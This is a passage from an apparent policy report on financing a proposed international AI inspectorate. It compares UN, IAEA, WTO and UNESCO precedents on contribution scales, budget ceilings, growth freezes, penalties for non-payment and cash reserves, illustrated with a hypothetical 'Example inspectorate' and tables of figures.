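The International Maritime Organization charges countries mainly by the tonnage of the ships that fly their flags, so Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands pay more than the United States or China. This happens because shipowners register their ships where it is cheap, not because anyone planned it as protection against great powers. Charging countries for the data centers on their territory could have a similar effect for an AI body as companies build in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, but for now most data centers are in the United States.

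The World Trade Organization charges members according to their trade, so the United States and China each owe roughly 11 percent of its budget, close to Palme's ceiling even though the WTO sets no ceiling. Small trading countries such as Singapore and the Netherlands pay a far larger share than they do at the UN. The WTO is also the best evidence that smaller shares limit the damage when a member stops paying, since the cuts it planned over the American arrears were painful but left it working.

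Argentina and Brazil each pay half the cost of ABACC, the joint nuclear inspectorate they founded in 1991. Inspectors from each country check the other's nuclear sites. Equal payment suits their equal obligations and avoids an argument about who is subsidizing whom. Each government also has a direct reason to pay, because its money buys inspections of its neighbor. The United States and China would have the same reason to fund a joint body, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has only those two paying at first. But the IAEA inspects the same Argentine and Brazilian sites under a separate agreement, so inspections would continue even if a missed payment stopped ABACC's work. An AI inspectorate's only backup would be national intelligence services.

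Computing power would be the worst basis for setting shares. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States hosted about 75 percent of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its database, and China about 15 percent. The database covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain, but no plausible correction would bring their combined share anywhere near 42 percent. Charging states for each chip they declared would also give them a reason to hide chips from the inspectors, whose job is to count them.

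| Way of dividing the bill | United States, percent | China, percent | The Example inspectorate's money lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget | 22 | 20 | 30 July |
| Share of world income | 25 | 18 | 24 July |
| UN peacekeeping | 26 | 24 | 1 July |
| Share of world trade | about 11 | about 11 | 11 October |
| Equal halves, two members | 50 | 50 | No money arrives |
| AI computing power | about 75 | about 15 | Early February |

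The last column keeps the assumptions of the starting case, with no cuts by management.

A ceiling could correct a bad contribution key. If the inspectorate charged states by computing power but capped each at 22 percent of the budget, the United States and China would together owe 44 percent. The other states would have to cover 56 percent instead of 10, so their bills would be more than five times what they would owe without the ceiling. Contributions would then hardly be based on computing power any more.

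### A 10 percent ceiling in the Example inspectorate

With a ceiling of 10 percent, the United States and China would owe 30 million dollars each instead of 66 million and 60 million. The other members would owe 240 million instead of 174 million, or 38 percent more. If both countries then stopped paying, the money would last until about 18 October at full spending, eleven weeks longer than under the UN scale.

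The effect on core work is more important. The 240 million is more than the 200 million that a year of inspections costs, so if management cut everything else on 1 January the inspectors would be paid all year, with 40 million to spare. The same would hold in the second year and the fifth. Even if management waited until the end of March to cut, it would finish the first year 15 million ahead. Other ceilings give these results (millions of dollars, both large contributors paying nothing):

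| Ceiling | Rise in other members' bills | Money lasts until, at full spending | Left after core work, cuts on 1 January | Left after core work, cuts at the end of March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 percent (as now) | None | 30 July | -26 | -51 |
| 15 percent | 21 percent | 12 September | 10 | -15 |
| 12.5 percent | 29 percent | 30 September | 25 | 0 |
| 10 percent | 38 percent | 18 October | 40 | 15 |

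A ceiling of about 16.7 percent is the highest that protects core work for a full year, and only if management cuts spending on the first day. Managers will usually wait a little, so 12.5 percent is more realistic. A lower ceiling leaves a margin in case other members pay late or not at all, which the example ignores but real organizations face. At 10 percent, one-sixth of the other members' contributions could go missing before the inspectors' pay was at risk.

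The lower ceiling also helps in the case that looked most likely at the end of the last section, where the United States pays nothing and China pays on 29 October. Without cuts, the inspectorate would have about 8 million dollars in unpaid bills when China's money arrived, instead of 74 million, and a small reserve could cover them.

A 10 percent ceiling requires a fairly large membership. It takes at least ten members to cover the budget, and with only ten, each would have to pay the full 10 percent.

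### Who pays instead

Japan's bill would rise from 20.8 million dollars to 28.7 million, or 9.6 percent of the budget, just under the ceiling. Germany's would rise from 17.1 million to 23.6 million and India's from 3.3 million to 4.6 million. The sums are small for these governments, but the principle is hard to defend. For each dollar of national income, Japan would pay more than four times as much as the United States. The country with the most AI to inspect would get the largest discount, partly funded by countries with hardly any AI industry.

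The best argument for the extra money is that it works as insurance. Japan would pay 8 million dollars a year for inspections that continue even if Washington or Beijing loses interest, and it may well want that more than either of them does. This could persuade a government that is worried about AI. It is much less likely to persuade India or Brazil, and a drafter might have to spare them the extra charge and ask Europe, Japan and South Korea for even more.

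Large payers might also care less about a body that costs them little. They watch budgets closely, push for efficiency and lend political weight, but they want something in return. *China ramps up push for more UN jobs* (Lynch, 2025) reports that China has been pressing for more UN posts for its nationals as its contributions have grown. An inspectorate could lose that kind of interest without much harm, since China has the second-largest AI industry and appointing its nationals to inspect data centers would be sensitive. Losing American interest would be worse, but the US payment stop at the UN makes it doubtful that a large bill secures it. There is also little sign that smaller bills get paid more reliably, since Washington fell behind on its payments to the OPCW and the WTO too.

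A ceiling that binds both countries does have one political advantage over the UN scale. Each would owe 30 million dollars, so neither could complain that it was paying more than its rival, and Beijing's bill would not rise in 2028 just because its income per head had risen slightly above the world average.

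## Deciding how the budget may grow

A ceiling divides the budget among members but doesn't determine how large it will be in ten years. A large contributor that pays in full every January can still leave an inspectorate underfunded by refusing to let its budget grow, without building up arrears or risking a penalty.

Members can refuse growth in two ways. Under zero real growth, they raise the budget only enough to cover inflation, so it buys the same amount each year. Under zero nominal growth, they don't raise it at all. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, a frozen budget keeps about 74 percent of its value after ten years (1/1.03^10). The Example inspectorate's 300 million dollars would then buy what 223 million buys today.

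Over the ten years, the losses total about 441 million dollars in today's prices. The United States and China would both have to stop all payments for three and a half years to cause the same loss.

A freeze also makes a later payment stop worse, because the other members' contributions lose value too. Their 174 million would be worth 130 million after ten years, while core inspection work would still cost 200 million. If both large contributors stopped paying then, the yearly gap for core work would be about 70 million instead of 26 million. Even with a 10 percent ceiling, the 240 million that other members would pay would no longer cover core work by the seventh year of a freeze.

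### The Geneva Group

The largest payers have coordinated their positions on budgets since 1964, when they set up the Geneva Group. Findlay (2016), in *What Price Nuclear Governance?*, a study of the IAEA's finances by a former Australian diplomat, describes it as a group of 17 countries that each pay more than 1 percent of the costs of UN organizations. Britain and the United States chair it permanently. In 2016 its members included Japan, Germany, Russia and Mexico, but not China. They agree on a position, then make separate statements at IAEA meetings, and they sometimes lobby the agency's management together.

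Western governments introduced zero real growth across the UN system in the 1980s to stop budgets rising year after year and force the organizations to become more efficient. Carlson and Tilemann complain in The Korea Times that the Geneva Group applied the policy to every organization regardless of its importance and later tightened it to zero nominal growth.

### The Kassebaum-Solomon amendment

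Each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and the budget needs a two-thirds majority. In the early 1980s, a coalition of states that paid very little could therefore pass increases that a handful of others had to fund. According to a United Nations record, some members blamed the growth of the budget on the "undisciplined attitude" of both the majority and the UN's staff.

Senator Nancy Kassebaum and Representative Gerald Solomon wrote the American response into law in August 1985. Their amendment, as quoted by the Heritage Foundation, limited the American share of the budget of the UN or any of its specialized agencies to 20 percent, instead of the 25 percent that the UN charged, until countries had votes on budget matters in proportion to their payments.

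Weighted voting would have required a change to the UN Charter, which was practically impossible. By December 1986 the United States had withheld $110 million of its $210 million yearly bill, mostly because of the amendment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials Cheer Adoption of Fiscal Reform by United Nations*. By then Kassebaum had indicated she would settle for a budget committee in which the big donors had strong influence.

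The Assembly gave her roughly that on 19 December 1986. The Secretary-General would present an outline of each two-year budget a year in advance, with a proposed total, and a contingency fund would limit spending on new tasks. The Assembly also asked him to cut staff posts by 15 percent within three years. A committee of 21 states would continue to make its budget recommendations by consensus, and the Assembly's own budget committee would seek "the broadest possible agreement". Vernon Walters, the American ambassador, called this arrangement "a two-way veto". But the UN's chief lawyer confirmed that the Charter's voting rule still applied, so consensus was only a political promise.

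Members largely kept the promise. In 1988 the Assembly adopted the outline of the next budget without a vote, though it had not adopted a budget unanimously since 1946. The UN had expected a short-term deficit of 390 million dollars at the end of 1986, and two years later it still expected one of about 320 million. The largest payers thus gained a lasting veto over budget growth, while the UN's cash only partly recovered.

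Congress repealed the Kassebaum-Solomon amendment in 1991 but later protected the veto. A 1994 law lets the president withhold 20 percent of the money for the UN or a specialized agency that abandons consensus budgeting, according to the notes in the United States Code's *Authorization of appropriations; payment of expenses* (2009). For the Example inspectorate, that would be 13 million dollars a year. The law as worded would not cover a body outside the UN system, though Congress could easily extend it.

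### Frozen budgets at the IAEA

No single state can formally block the IAEA's budget. The agency's statute, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), requires only a two-thirds majority on the Board of Governors, where each member has one vote. That is 24 votes if all 35 governors take part. In practice, the members seek consensus, and the budget has had zero real growth in most years since 1985.

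The IAEA's workload has grown. Findlay cites an estimate by the US National Nuclear Security Administration that the number of facilities under safeguards (the IAEA's inspection system) more than tripled over 25 years. The stock of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium under safeguards grew sixfold. Yet when he wrote, the number of inspectors had stayed at around 250 for several years. (Carlson and Tilemann's figure of 800 probably includes analysts and technical staff.) The IAEA used remote cameras for some of the extra work.

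Increases in the IAEA's budget were rare and hard to get. In 2003, with the support of George W. Bush's administration, the agency's Board added $15 million to a budget of $245 million, with the increase to reach $25 million by 2007. The IAEA called this its first significant increase in more than 15 years. In 2007 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked for 22 percent more and got only an inflation adjustment. Barack Obama had promised as a candidate to double the budget over four years, according to World Nuclear News' *Bumpy road to budget deal*. His administration led the push for more money, but the agency's increase for 2010 was only 2.7 percent above inflation.

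The main opposition that time came from ten other states rather than Washington. They included Japan, Canada, Italy and Britain, and had written a letter protesting ElBaradei's request. The United States had often argued that spending on legal duties such as safeguards should not count as growth, while Canada and Japan wanted a strict limit. The roles reversed in 2013, when automatic budget cuts at home led the American delegation to refuse even an increase for inflation until July.

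If the ceiling discussed in the previous section were set at 10 percent, every extra 10 million dollars in the inspectorate's budget would cost the United States 1 million instead of 2.2 million, so Washington might object less to increases. Japan and Germany would pay a larger share of each increase than they do now, and Japan, at least, has a record of resisting increases.

The IAEA's management proposed zero real growth for 2026 and 2027, but the members agreed on zero nominal growth. According to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), the regular budget stays at 442.1 million euros, a loss of 3.8 percent a year, or 51 million euros over the two years. The loss compounds, from about 17 million in the first year to 34 million in the second.

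Hardly anyone defended the freeze afterwards. The G-77 and China (2026), speaking for developing countries, said the budget fell below what the agency needed and insisted that skipping the agreed inflation adjustment set no precedent. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026), the European Union warned that repeated freezes "will not be sustainable over time", but accepted the 2027 budget "in the spirit of consensus". Neither statement names the governments that demanded the freeze. The two groups might well have had the votes to overrule those governments, but they would have been outvoting states whose money the agency was already short of.

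### Voluntary money from the same payers

The IAEA fills much of the gap with voluntary contributions. Carlson and Tilemann describe governments that insist on lean budgets and then pay separately for the programs they consider vital. The United States has long done this on a large scale, and China now gives substantial sums too. Kessler, a US State Department official, described the same pattern for inspections in *Zero-Real Growth Budgets and External Support* (1989). The safeguards budget had stopped growing in real terms while the amount of material to inspect increased, and national support programs had become an important source of help.

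In 2004 the IAEA spent 103.7 million dollars from its regular budget and 16.3 million from voluntary contributions on safeguards, according to its *Annual Report 2004* (2005). For 2026 it lists 159.4 million euros of operational work across all its programs that the regular budget doesn't cover, about a fifth of the 758.9 million euros that its whole program for the year would cost.

Inspections in Iran show how precarious voluntary funding can be. In August 2015 the agency needed 800,000 euros a month for extra monitoring under an interim nuclear deal, and the voluntary funds for it were due to run out within weeks. Findlay expected donors to cover the cost because they supported the deal, but worried about what would happen once they lost interest. He also notes that voluntary money usually pays only for one-year contracts, which puts off many of the best experts. An AI inspectorate would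 have the same trouble recruiting chip engineers, who have better offers elsewhere.

Gifts with conditions also give donors influence over the program, but the larger problem for an inspectorate's payroll is reliance on a few donors. If the Example inspectorate's budget were frozen for ten years and the United States and China made up the lost 77 million dollars with gifts, they would supply 57 percent of its income instead of 42 percent. They could stop the gifts at any time without owing anything.

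### The case for restraint

The large payers reasonably argue that an organization that can count on more money every year has little reason to drop old tasks, and that a majority made up of states that pay almost nothing has little reason to make it do so. Findlay, who wants a bigger IAEA budget, concedes that the agency's management sometimes asked for large increases with thin evidence during a financial crisis.

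Budget pressure may also have made the IAEA more efficient. In 2012 the UN's Joint Inspection Unit credited zero real growth with this effect. Yukiya Amano, who succeeded ElBaradei, had each department cut its budget by 5 percent and then bid for new projects with the savings. Member states told the Joint Inspection Unit that they considered the agency one of the better-run UN organizations. The United States still argues that tight budgets improve efficiency, and praised the UN's reduced 2026 budget as "leaner and better prioritized", according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*.

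However, efficiency gains run out. In a 1998 speech reproduced by the Acronym Institute, ElBaradei told the Board that the agency was close to that point. For 2026 and 2027 the IAEA found 4.4 million euros in new savings, less than a tenth of what it loses to the freeze.

A freeze also tends to hit investment first, because managers can postpone buying equipment more easily than paying salaries. The IAEA's laboratories near Vienna decayed until they no longer met the agency's own safety recommendations, and in 2016 it had no money budgeted to replace more than 200 old surveillance cameras. Postponing such purchases would be especially short-sighted in an AI inspectorate, where better monitoring equipment is the most likely way to make inspections cheaper.

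### Clauses for an AI inspectorate

Automatic indexation, which raises the budget with prices each year, is the simplest protection. The IAEA has an agreed method for calculating the adjustment, but its members decided not to apply it. The founding treaty should therefore make indexation the default, so that the budget rises unless members vote to stop it. Under a consensus rule, a single government could then block a cut as easily as it can now block an increase.

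Indexation does not cover a growing workload. If the number of sites under an AI inspectorate grew as fast as the IAEA's did, by about 4.5 percent a year, it would be 55 percent higher after ten years. At a constant cost per site, core work would rise from 200 million dollars to about 310 million in today's prices. If the budget were completely frozen, core work would cost more than the entire budget by the sixth year, even if every member paid.

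The second clause therefore adjusts the core budget for the number of inspected sites as well as for prices. The table shows year ten in today's prices, with sites growing at the IAEA's rate and the United States and China paying nothing:

| Budget rule | Total budget, million dollars | Share of core work that other members' money covers, UN scale | The same with a 10 percent ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
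| Today, for comparison | 300 | 87 percent | 120 percent |
| Zero nominal growth | 223 | 42 percent | 58 percent |
| Indexed to prices | 300 | 56 percent | 77 percent |
| Indexed to prices and sites | 410 | 77 percent | 106 percent |

Only the last rule combined with a ceiling keeps the inspectors paid. The figures are probably too pessimistic, since the IAEA handled its extra sites without hiring inspectors in proportion. The formula could allow for this, and offer the large payers a concession, by deducting 1 percent a year for efficiency, which would cut the budget in year ten by about 30 million.

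The number of sites is a crude basis for budget growth. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cover any cluster above 16 H100 chips, so a server room would count as much as a data center with 100,000 chips. Planned inspection days would be a better measure, but the inspectorate plans those itself, so an outside auditor would have to check them.

Members with no data centers would also object to paying for more inspections elsewhere. Developing countries made the same complaint about nuclear inspections, and in 1971 the IAEA's Board gave them a discount that the richest members paid for. If an AI inspectorate offered a similar discount without limiting how much the richest members had to cover, it would depend even more on its two largest contributors.

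Multi-year budgets give members fewer occasions to fight over money. The IAEA has planned two years at a time since 1999, but its members still vote every year because the treaty amendment that would end the annual vote had, by 2015, only 57 of the 108 ratifications it needed. An AI inspectorate should have a clause allowing multi-year budgets from the start. But a longer budget also locks in a bad deal, as the IAEA's two-year freeze did, and without indexation it may be worse than an annual one.

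The IAEA's experience suggests that a two-thirds majority rule is of little use if the largest payers expect consensus and can punish decisions made without it. A double majority might suit them better. Changes to the budget formula could require the votes of two-thirds of the members, including states that together pay more than half of the budget. If members paid the same shares as at the UN, neither the United States nor China could block a decision alone, and even together they would need at least two other large payers to do so. This rule would give the largest payers part of what Kassebaum wanted, and a new organization could put it in its founding treaty without amending the UN Charter.

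An outvoted government could still withhold its money, as the United States did in 1986. It would have less reason to complain if the budget increase followed from a formula it had accepted on joining. Washington and Beijing would be most likely to accept such a formula before the inspectorate exists, while each still wants the other to submit to inspections.

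## Penalties for members that do not pay

A government that loses a vote on the budget can still refuse to pay its share. Under most founding treaties, the penalty is the loss of the member's vote, but only after a long delay. In the Example inspectorate, a state that stopped paying would keep its vote for two years, while a joint American and Chinese stop would empty the accounts in seven months.

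### Article 19 of the UN Charter

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member has no vote in the General Assembly if its arrears equal or exceed the contributions due from it for the preceding two full years. The Assembly can let the member vote anyway if the failure to pay was beyond its control. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The Liquidity Crisis at the United Nations* (2024), UN bills are due within 30 days, but there is no other penalty for paying late, and the threat of losing the vote is the main incentive to pay at all.

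The rule mostly affects small or troubled countries. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lebanon, South Sudan Lose UN Voting Rights Over Dues* reports that Lebanon, South Sudan, Dominica, Equatorial Guinea and Gabon lost their votes in 2023, while the Assembly exempted three other African states. In January 2026 Venezuela had no vote and owed 38 million dollars to the regular budget, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The United States owed nearly 2.2 billion dollars and could still vote, because Article 19 compares each member's debt with its own bills.

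Suppose the United States stops paying the Example inspectorate on 1 January. It owes 66 million dollars that year and 66 million the next, so its arrears reach the threshold of 132 million on 1 January of the third year. If China has stopped paying too, the inspectorate's accounts will by then have been empty for about 17 months.

A member can also easily stay under the threshold. A payment of one dollar would leave the United States just short of two years' arrears and keep its vote for the third year. To vote in the fourth, it would have to pay $66 million by the end of the third, and the same every year after that. Over five years it would pay $198 million of the $330 million it owed and never lose its vote. If China did the same and both paid on the last possible day, the inspectorate would wait three years for more than a token payment from either. The gap for core work would reach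 $78 million in the meantime.

### The Soviet Union's vote in 1964

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union refused to pay for UN peacekeeping forces in the Middle East and the Congo. It argued that only the Security Council, where it had a veto, could order such operations and decide who paid for them. France also refused to pay for the Congo force. The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the costs were "expenses of the Organization", which the Charter obliges members to share.

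In its *Certain Expenses* opinion of July 1962, the International Court of Justice found by nine votes to five that the disputed peacekeeping costs were expenses of the UN, because the money was spent on carrying out one of the UN's purposes. By the same reasoning, if a member of an AI inspectorate deducted its share of the cost of an inspection it considered improper, the deduction would count as arrears. But the opinion was only advisory, and neither the Soviet Union nor France paid.

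By the time the Assembly met in December 1964, the Soviet Union owed more than two years of contributions, and the United States wanted it to lose its vote. Soviet diplomats argued that this would take a two-thirds majority, and hinted that their country might leave the UN. The other delegations avoided the question by hardly voting at all, so the dispute over one member's penalty disrupted the whole Assembly. For the entire session it adopted only what nobody objected to, and it filled seats on the Security Council through private consultations.

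In August 1965 the American ambassador to the UN, Arthur Goldberg, dropped the demand that members in arrears lose their vote in the General Assembly under Article 19. He said that if other countries could refuse to pay for activities they disliked, the United States reserved the right to do the same. It has often withheld payments since 1980.

Article 19 was worded just as automatically then as it is now. In January 2026 the UN's spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, told reporters that the loss of a vote was not the Secretary-General's decision because it was in the Charter, according to China Daily (2026). That is true for a debtor like Dominica, but nobody has yet tested the rule in the Assembly on a country that could wreck the session.

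### How close the United States is to losing its vote

Washington came close to losing its vote in the UN General Assembly at the end of the 1990s. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026) reports that Congress then passed the Helms-Biden law, under which the United States would pay its arrears in return for a lower share of UN dues. Washington paid enough in December 1999 to vote the following year.

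The United States recently came close, again, to losing its UN vote. At the end of September 2025 it owed the UN about $3.9 billion, including peacekeeping. *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?* (casquebleu, 2025), a post by the UN finance researcher Eugene Chen, estimated that the debt could exceed $5.3 billion in 2026. The United States might then need to pay about $1 billion to keep its vote in 2027, which implies that the threshold for losing it is a debt of roughly $4.3 billion.

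In September 2026 Washington paid the UN $827 million. UN spokesman Farhan Haq said the United States was no longer at risk of losing its vote in 2027, according to the Thai news report *สหรัฐยอมจ่าย 725 ล้านดอลล์ให้ UN หวังรักษาสิทธิออกเสียงใน UNGA* (RYT9, 2026). Legis1 puts the US debt at the end of that month at $4.26 billion, barely below Chen's threshold.

The size of the payment suggests that Washington wanted to keep its vote, and that Article 19 therefore worked. But the payment may instead have been linked to UN reforms. The Congressional Research Service notes that in April the administration reportedly told other members it would pay a significant part of its debt in 2026 if the UN changed its pension system and abolished more senior posts. Washington could have had both motives, and in either case the UN received much less than it was owed.

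To vote in the UN General Assembly in 2028, the United States would have to pay about a full year's bill during 2027, roughly 2 billion dollars at current rates. Chen thought such a payment highly unlikely and expected the country to lose its vote there before Donald Trump's term ends. He did not expect it to leave the UN over this, because it would keep its vote and veto in the Security Council.

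Brett Schaefer, a conservative critic of UN spending, told GZERO Media that losing the Assembly vote would be more symbolic than practical for the US. An opinion piece in Israel's *Jerusalem Post*, "Should the US keep paying billions to the United Nations?", argues that Washington shouldn't pay billions to preserve a single vote. The argument has some force because most Assembly resolutions are not binding.

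Losing a vote would matter more in an inspectorate whose members decide on limits, inspections and budgets. The double majority proposed in the last section could exclude the contributions of suspended members. If the United States and China, the two largest payers, were both suspended, two-thirds of the remaining members could then pass a new budget formula if they paid just over 29 percent of the total budget. That would give both countries a strong reason to avoid suspension. Such a rule would not work under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because its Executive Council would start with only two members and suspending one would leave the other in sole charge.

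### UNESCO since 2011

The United States lost its vote in the General Conference, UNESCO's assembly of all members, in November 2013 for not paying its dues. It had stopped paying in October 2011, as soon as UNESCO admitted Palestine as a full member, because American laws from the 1990s forbid funding any UN agency that does so. The agency lost over a fifth of its budget.

The United States still did not pay UNESCO after losing its vote in the General Conference. The Obama administration wanted to pay, but Congress would not change the law, so the penalty affected diplomats who already agreed with UNESCO. The other members did not press very hard either, since they re-elected the United States to the Executive Board in 2015.

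When the Trump administration announced in 2017 that it would leave UNESCO, it listed the growing U.S. arrears among its reasons. This is the best evidence for the objection that a great power will leave an organization that punishes it. Washington seems to have objected more to the debt than to the loss of its vote, and it also complained of what it called anti-Israel bias. The United States rejoined in 2023, partly because Biden officials wanted a say in UNESCO's work on AI ethics. It has since given notice again and is due to leave this month, according to CSIS's *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?*.

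However, many American departures have nothing to do with penalties. Washington chose the 66 organizations it turned away from in January 2026 by reviewing which ones served its interests. An AI inspectorate could easily end up on such a list even if it never penalized anyone.

### Similar clauses elsewhere

The IAEA and the OPCW copied the two-year threshold, but a member that reaches it loses its vote throughout the organization, including on the smaller boards that run it. The treaty banning nuclear tests has the same clause but has not entered into force. The Vienna commission preparing for the treaty takes away a state's vote if the state has not paid its bill in full after 365 days. UNESCO counts the current year's bill as part of the debt, so token payments do not protect a member's vote.

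The table applies each rule to the Example inspectorate. The last two columns show how long the United States would keep its vote after it stopped paying.

| Rule | When a member loses its vote | If it pays nothing | If it pays a fifth of the first bill and then nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN, IAEA, OPCW | Arrears reach the last two full years' contributions | 24 months | 36 months |
| UNESCO | Debt exceeds this year's and last year's contributions together | 24 months | 24 months |
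| Test-ban commission | A bill is not fully paid after 365 days | 12 months | 12 months |

By mid-October 2026, the United States had paid the OPCW a fifth of its contribution for the year. If it owed nothing from earlier years and paid nothing more, it would keep its vote there until January 2029, more than two years after the OPCW paused its operations because it lacked the rest of that money.

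The two-year rule may well have been enough to deter prolonged default at the IAEA, as Carlson and Tilemann argue in The Korea Times, since the largest contributors have paid late without falling two years behind. But the rule doesn't prevent late payment, and the agency came within weeks of running out of cash while its largest payers kept their votes. Even if the United States had owed everything that members left unpaid in 2025, its debt would have been well short of two years of its contributions.

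The World Trade Organization almost always decides by consensus, so taking away votes would mean little. It uses graded penalties instead. Delegates from a member that is a year behind cannot chair WTO bodies and do not receive formal documents. After three years, the WTO classes the member as inactive and withdraws most training and technical help. These penalties start earlier than Article 19, and no member has left because of them. But a government can end the embarrassment with one payment, and the United States has moved in and out of the lowest grade this way.

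### Interest and lost credits

Late payment currently costs a government nothing, and interest would change that. The International Telecommunication Union charges 3 percent a year for the first six months and 6 percent after that. At those rates, China would owe the Example inspectorate about 2 million dollars in interest if it paid its 60 million dollar contribution on 29 October. A finance ministry would notice that charge, but it would not disrupt inspections or give any member a serious reason to leave.

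Charging interest does little against a state that has stopped paying. After two years the United States would owe about 142 million dollars instead of 132 million, and the inspectorate would have received none of it. Congress might not pay the extra 10 million even after it resumed contributions. Since the 1980s, US spending laws have barred paying the American share of interest on loans that international organizations take out.

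Instead of charging members interest, the UN until recently had to credit them for unspent money on their next bills, even if the money was unspent because the UN never received it. In May the UN's head of management warned that it would have to give back about 1.3 billion dollars in 2027, according to UN meeting records. At the end of June the General Assembly revised the rules to ease the UN's cash shortage.

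In the Example inspectorate, the old UN rule would reward a payment stop. If management cut the 100 million of non-core work because the United States and China had not paid, the United States would receive a credit of 22 million and China 20 million, for money they had never contributed. Navarro proposes that members in arrears should get no credits. Drafters should adopt this, since it saves cash and a government that had not paid would find it hard to object to losing the credit.

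### A shorter deadline

The simplest way to strengthen the vote rule is to copy the test-ban commission and require full payment within a year. The deadline could hardly be much shorter. The American budget year starts in October, so Washington usually pays late in the year even when it intends to pay, and China has also paid in the autumn. Both countries would miss a six-month deadline almost every year, and the other members would soon get used to waiving the penalty.

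The treaty should also make it harder for members to avoid suspending a debtor, as the Assembly did in 1964. The inspectorate's auditor could publish the list of suspended members every January without needing a decision that anyone could block, and a member that had not paid would need a two-thirds vote to regain its rights. A determined great power could still threaten to leave, and a majority might give in, but the majority would have to do so openly.

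### Taking away a board seat

Article 19 applies only to votes in the General Assembly, so in 2023 Gabon lost its vote there but kept its vote in the Security Council. The board of an AI inspectorate would probably see inspection findings first and decide what to do about them, so losing a seat on it would hurt a member much more than losing a vote in a yearly conference.

The World Anti-Doping Agency, which oversees drug testing in sport, bars countries that do not pay from its board and executive committee. The United States lost its place under this rule after withholding its contribution of about 3.6 million dollars for 2024, and it still did not pay that year. American officials were angry about how the agency had handled positive tests by Chinese swimmers, and exclusion gave them another grievance but no reason to pay.

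Barring members that do not pay from board meetings would be especially risky in an AI inspectorate. If the United States were barred when the board discussed a suspicious data center in Texas, it could reasonably refuse to accept the conclusion. A better rule would suspend the debtor's vote on the board and its right to chair meetings, but let it attend, speak and respond to findings about itself.

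### Withholding data or certificates

Washington and Beijing would each want an AI inspectorate mainly to learn about the other's data centers. The strongest penalty for not paying is therefore to withhold that information, which satellites and spies could not fully replace.

Withholding inspection findings from a member that does not pay is the most dangerous penalty because it could end the agreement. Each side keeps to the limits because it can see that the other does. If the United States lost access to the findings on China over an unpaid bill of $66 million, while China still received those on the United States, American officials would assume that China was breaking the limits. They might close their own data centers to inspectors or start a prohibited training run because they believed China had already begun one. The inspectorate would also lose American intelligence tips, which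 it would need to choose sites for challenge inspections.

The inspectorate could withhold extras from members in arrears, such as technical studies, model evaluations for their own use, training places and new jobs for their nationals. All members would still receive its conclusions on whether each state complied, and any alarm about a forbidden training run. Losing new jobs might matter to China, which has pressed for more posts at the UN. But the inspectorate could hardly refuse to hire American chip engineers, so the hiring ban would have to exempt technical staff.

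The inspectorate could certify data centers that pass inspection, and members could agree to sell advanced chips only to certified ones. If the inspectorate withheld certificates from a debtor's data centers, the debtor's AI companies would lobby their government to pay, and in Washington such companies have more influence than a UN-style secretariat does. But withholding certificates over money would make them less useful, because nobody could tell whether an uncertified American data center had failed inspection or lacked a certificate only because the United States had not paid. A great power could also forbid its companies to take part, or build its own certification scheme with its allies.

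| Penalty | Would it push a great power to leave? | Does it harm verification? |
|---|---|---|
| Interest and loss of credits | Very unlikely | No |
| Loss of vote after 12 months | Possibly, as a pretext | No, if the member can still attend and speak |
| Loss of board seat | More likely | Yes, because the member may reject findings |
| Loss of findings on other states | Likely | Severely |
| Loss of certificates | Likely, or a rival scheme | Yes, because certificates stop showing compliance |

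A drafter can safely combine the first two. A long notice period for withdrawal would also help a little. At UNESCO, a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the year after the one in which the member gives notice. The member owes dues until then, though a government that is leaving may not pay them.

### What the penalties are worth in cash

Suppose these rules work perfectly on the Example inspectorate, and the United States and China, to keep their votes, each pay their full contribution on 31 December, the last day allowed. At full spending, the inspectorate would still run out of money on 30 July. This would happen every year, because members that are never more than 12 months late face no penalty except interest. Even if management cut everything except core work each January, the inspectorate would need 26 million dollars in the bank every autumn to keep its inspectors at work.

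## Building a cash reserve and rules for using it

That $26 million would have to come from a working capital fund, a cash reserve that members pay into and the organization borrows from while it waits for contributions. The UN's fund holds $250 million and the IAEA's about €15 million. Neither covers a month of spending, so they help when a government pays late but would hardly help if it stopped paying.

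### How the fund works

Members finance the UN's Working Capital Fund with deposits, called advances, in proportion to their shares of the budget. According to the UN Secretariat's *Assessment of Member States’ advances to the Working Capital Fund for 2025* (2025), the advance was 55 million dollars for the United States and 50 million for China. Members don't pay this every year. When the scale of assessments changes, the Secretariat recalculates the advances and settles the difference. In 2025 China had to add 11.9 million dollars because its share had risen, and Japan got 2.8 million off its other dues.

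When its budget runs short, the UN borrows from its reserve fund and repays the loan as contributions arrive. If a contribution never arrives, the UN cannot repay the loan, and the fund is left with only a claim on the state that owes the contribution.

The 250 million dollars covers about 26 days of the 3.45 billion dollar budget that IISD reported for 2026.

### The UN's emergency loans

The UN has two more places to borrow from: a second reserve called the Special Account, and cash left over from closed war crimes tribunals. It used all of them in the autumn of 2024. Its controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, described the sequence to the budget committee a year later (UN, *With Member States Still Owing $1.87 Billion in Mandatory Contributions*, 2025).

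The UN started 2024 with only 67 million dollars in reserves, because members had ended the previous year 859 million in arrears. It then had to give members 114 million in credits for money it had not spent. Spending the full budget would have led to default by August, so in January management decided to hold back 350 million. Even so, the UN borrowed the whole working capital fund to meet the September payroll. In October it took 226.9 million from the Special Account, and on 1 November it took 130 million from the closed tribunals to pay that month's salaries. It almost ran out of cash in December. Large payments to the UN at the end of that month allowed it to repay the tribunals and the Special Account, but not the working capital fund.

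The UN's fund was therefore empty just before the American payment stop of 2025. By the end of that September, the UN had again borrowed everything in the fund and expected to need the Special Account in October. PassBlue's *The UN Chief’s Plan to Ease the Organization’s Cash Crunch* (2026) reports that the UN began 2026 with no cash reserves.

The three loans in 2024 totaled $607 million, about two months of spending. An AI inspectorate would have no closed tribunals to borrow from, so it would need all of that money in its own fund.

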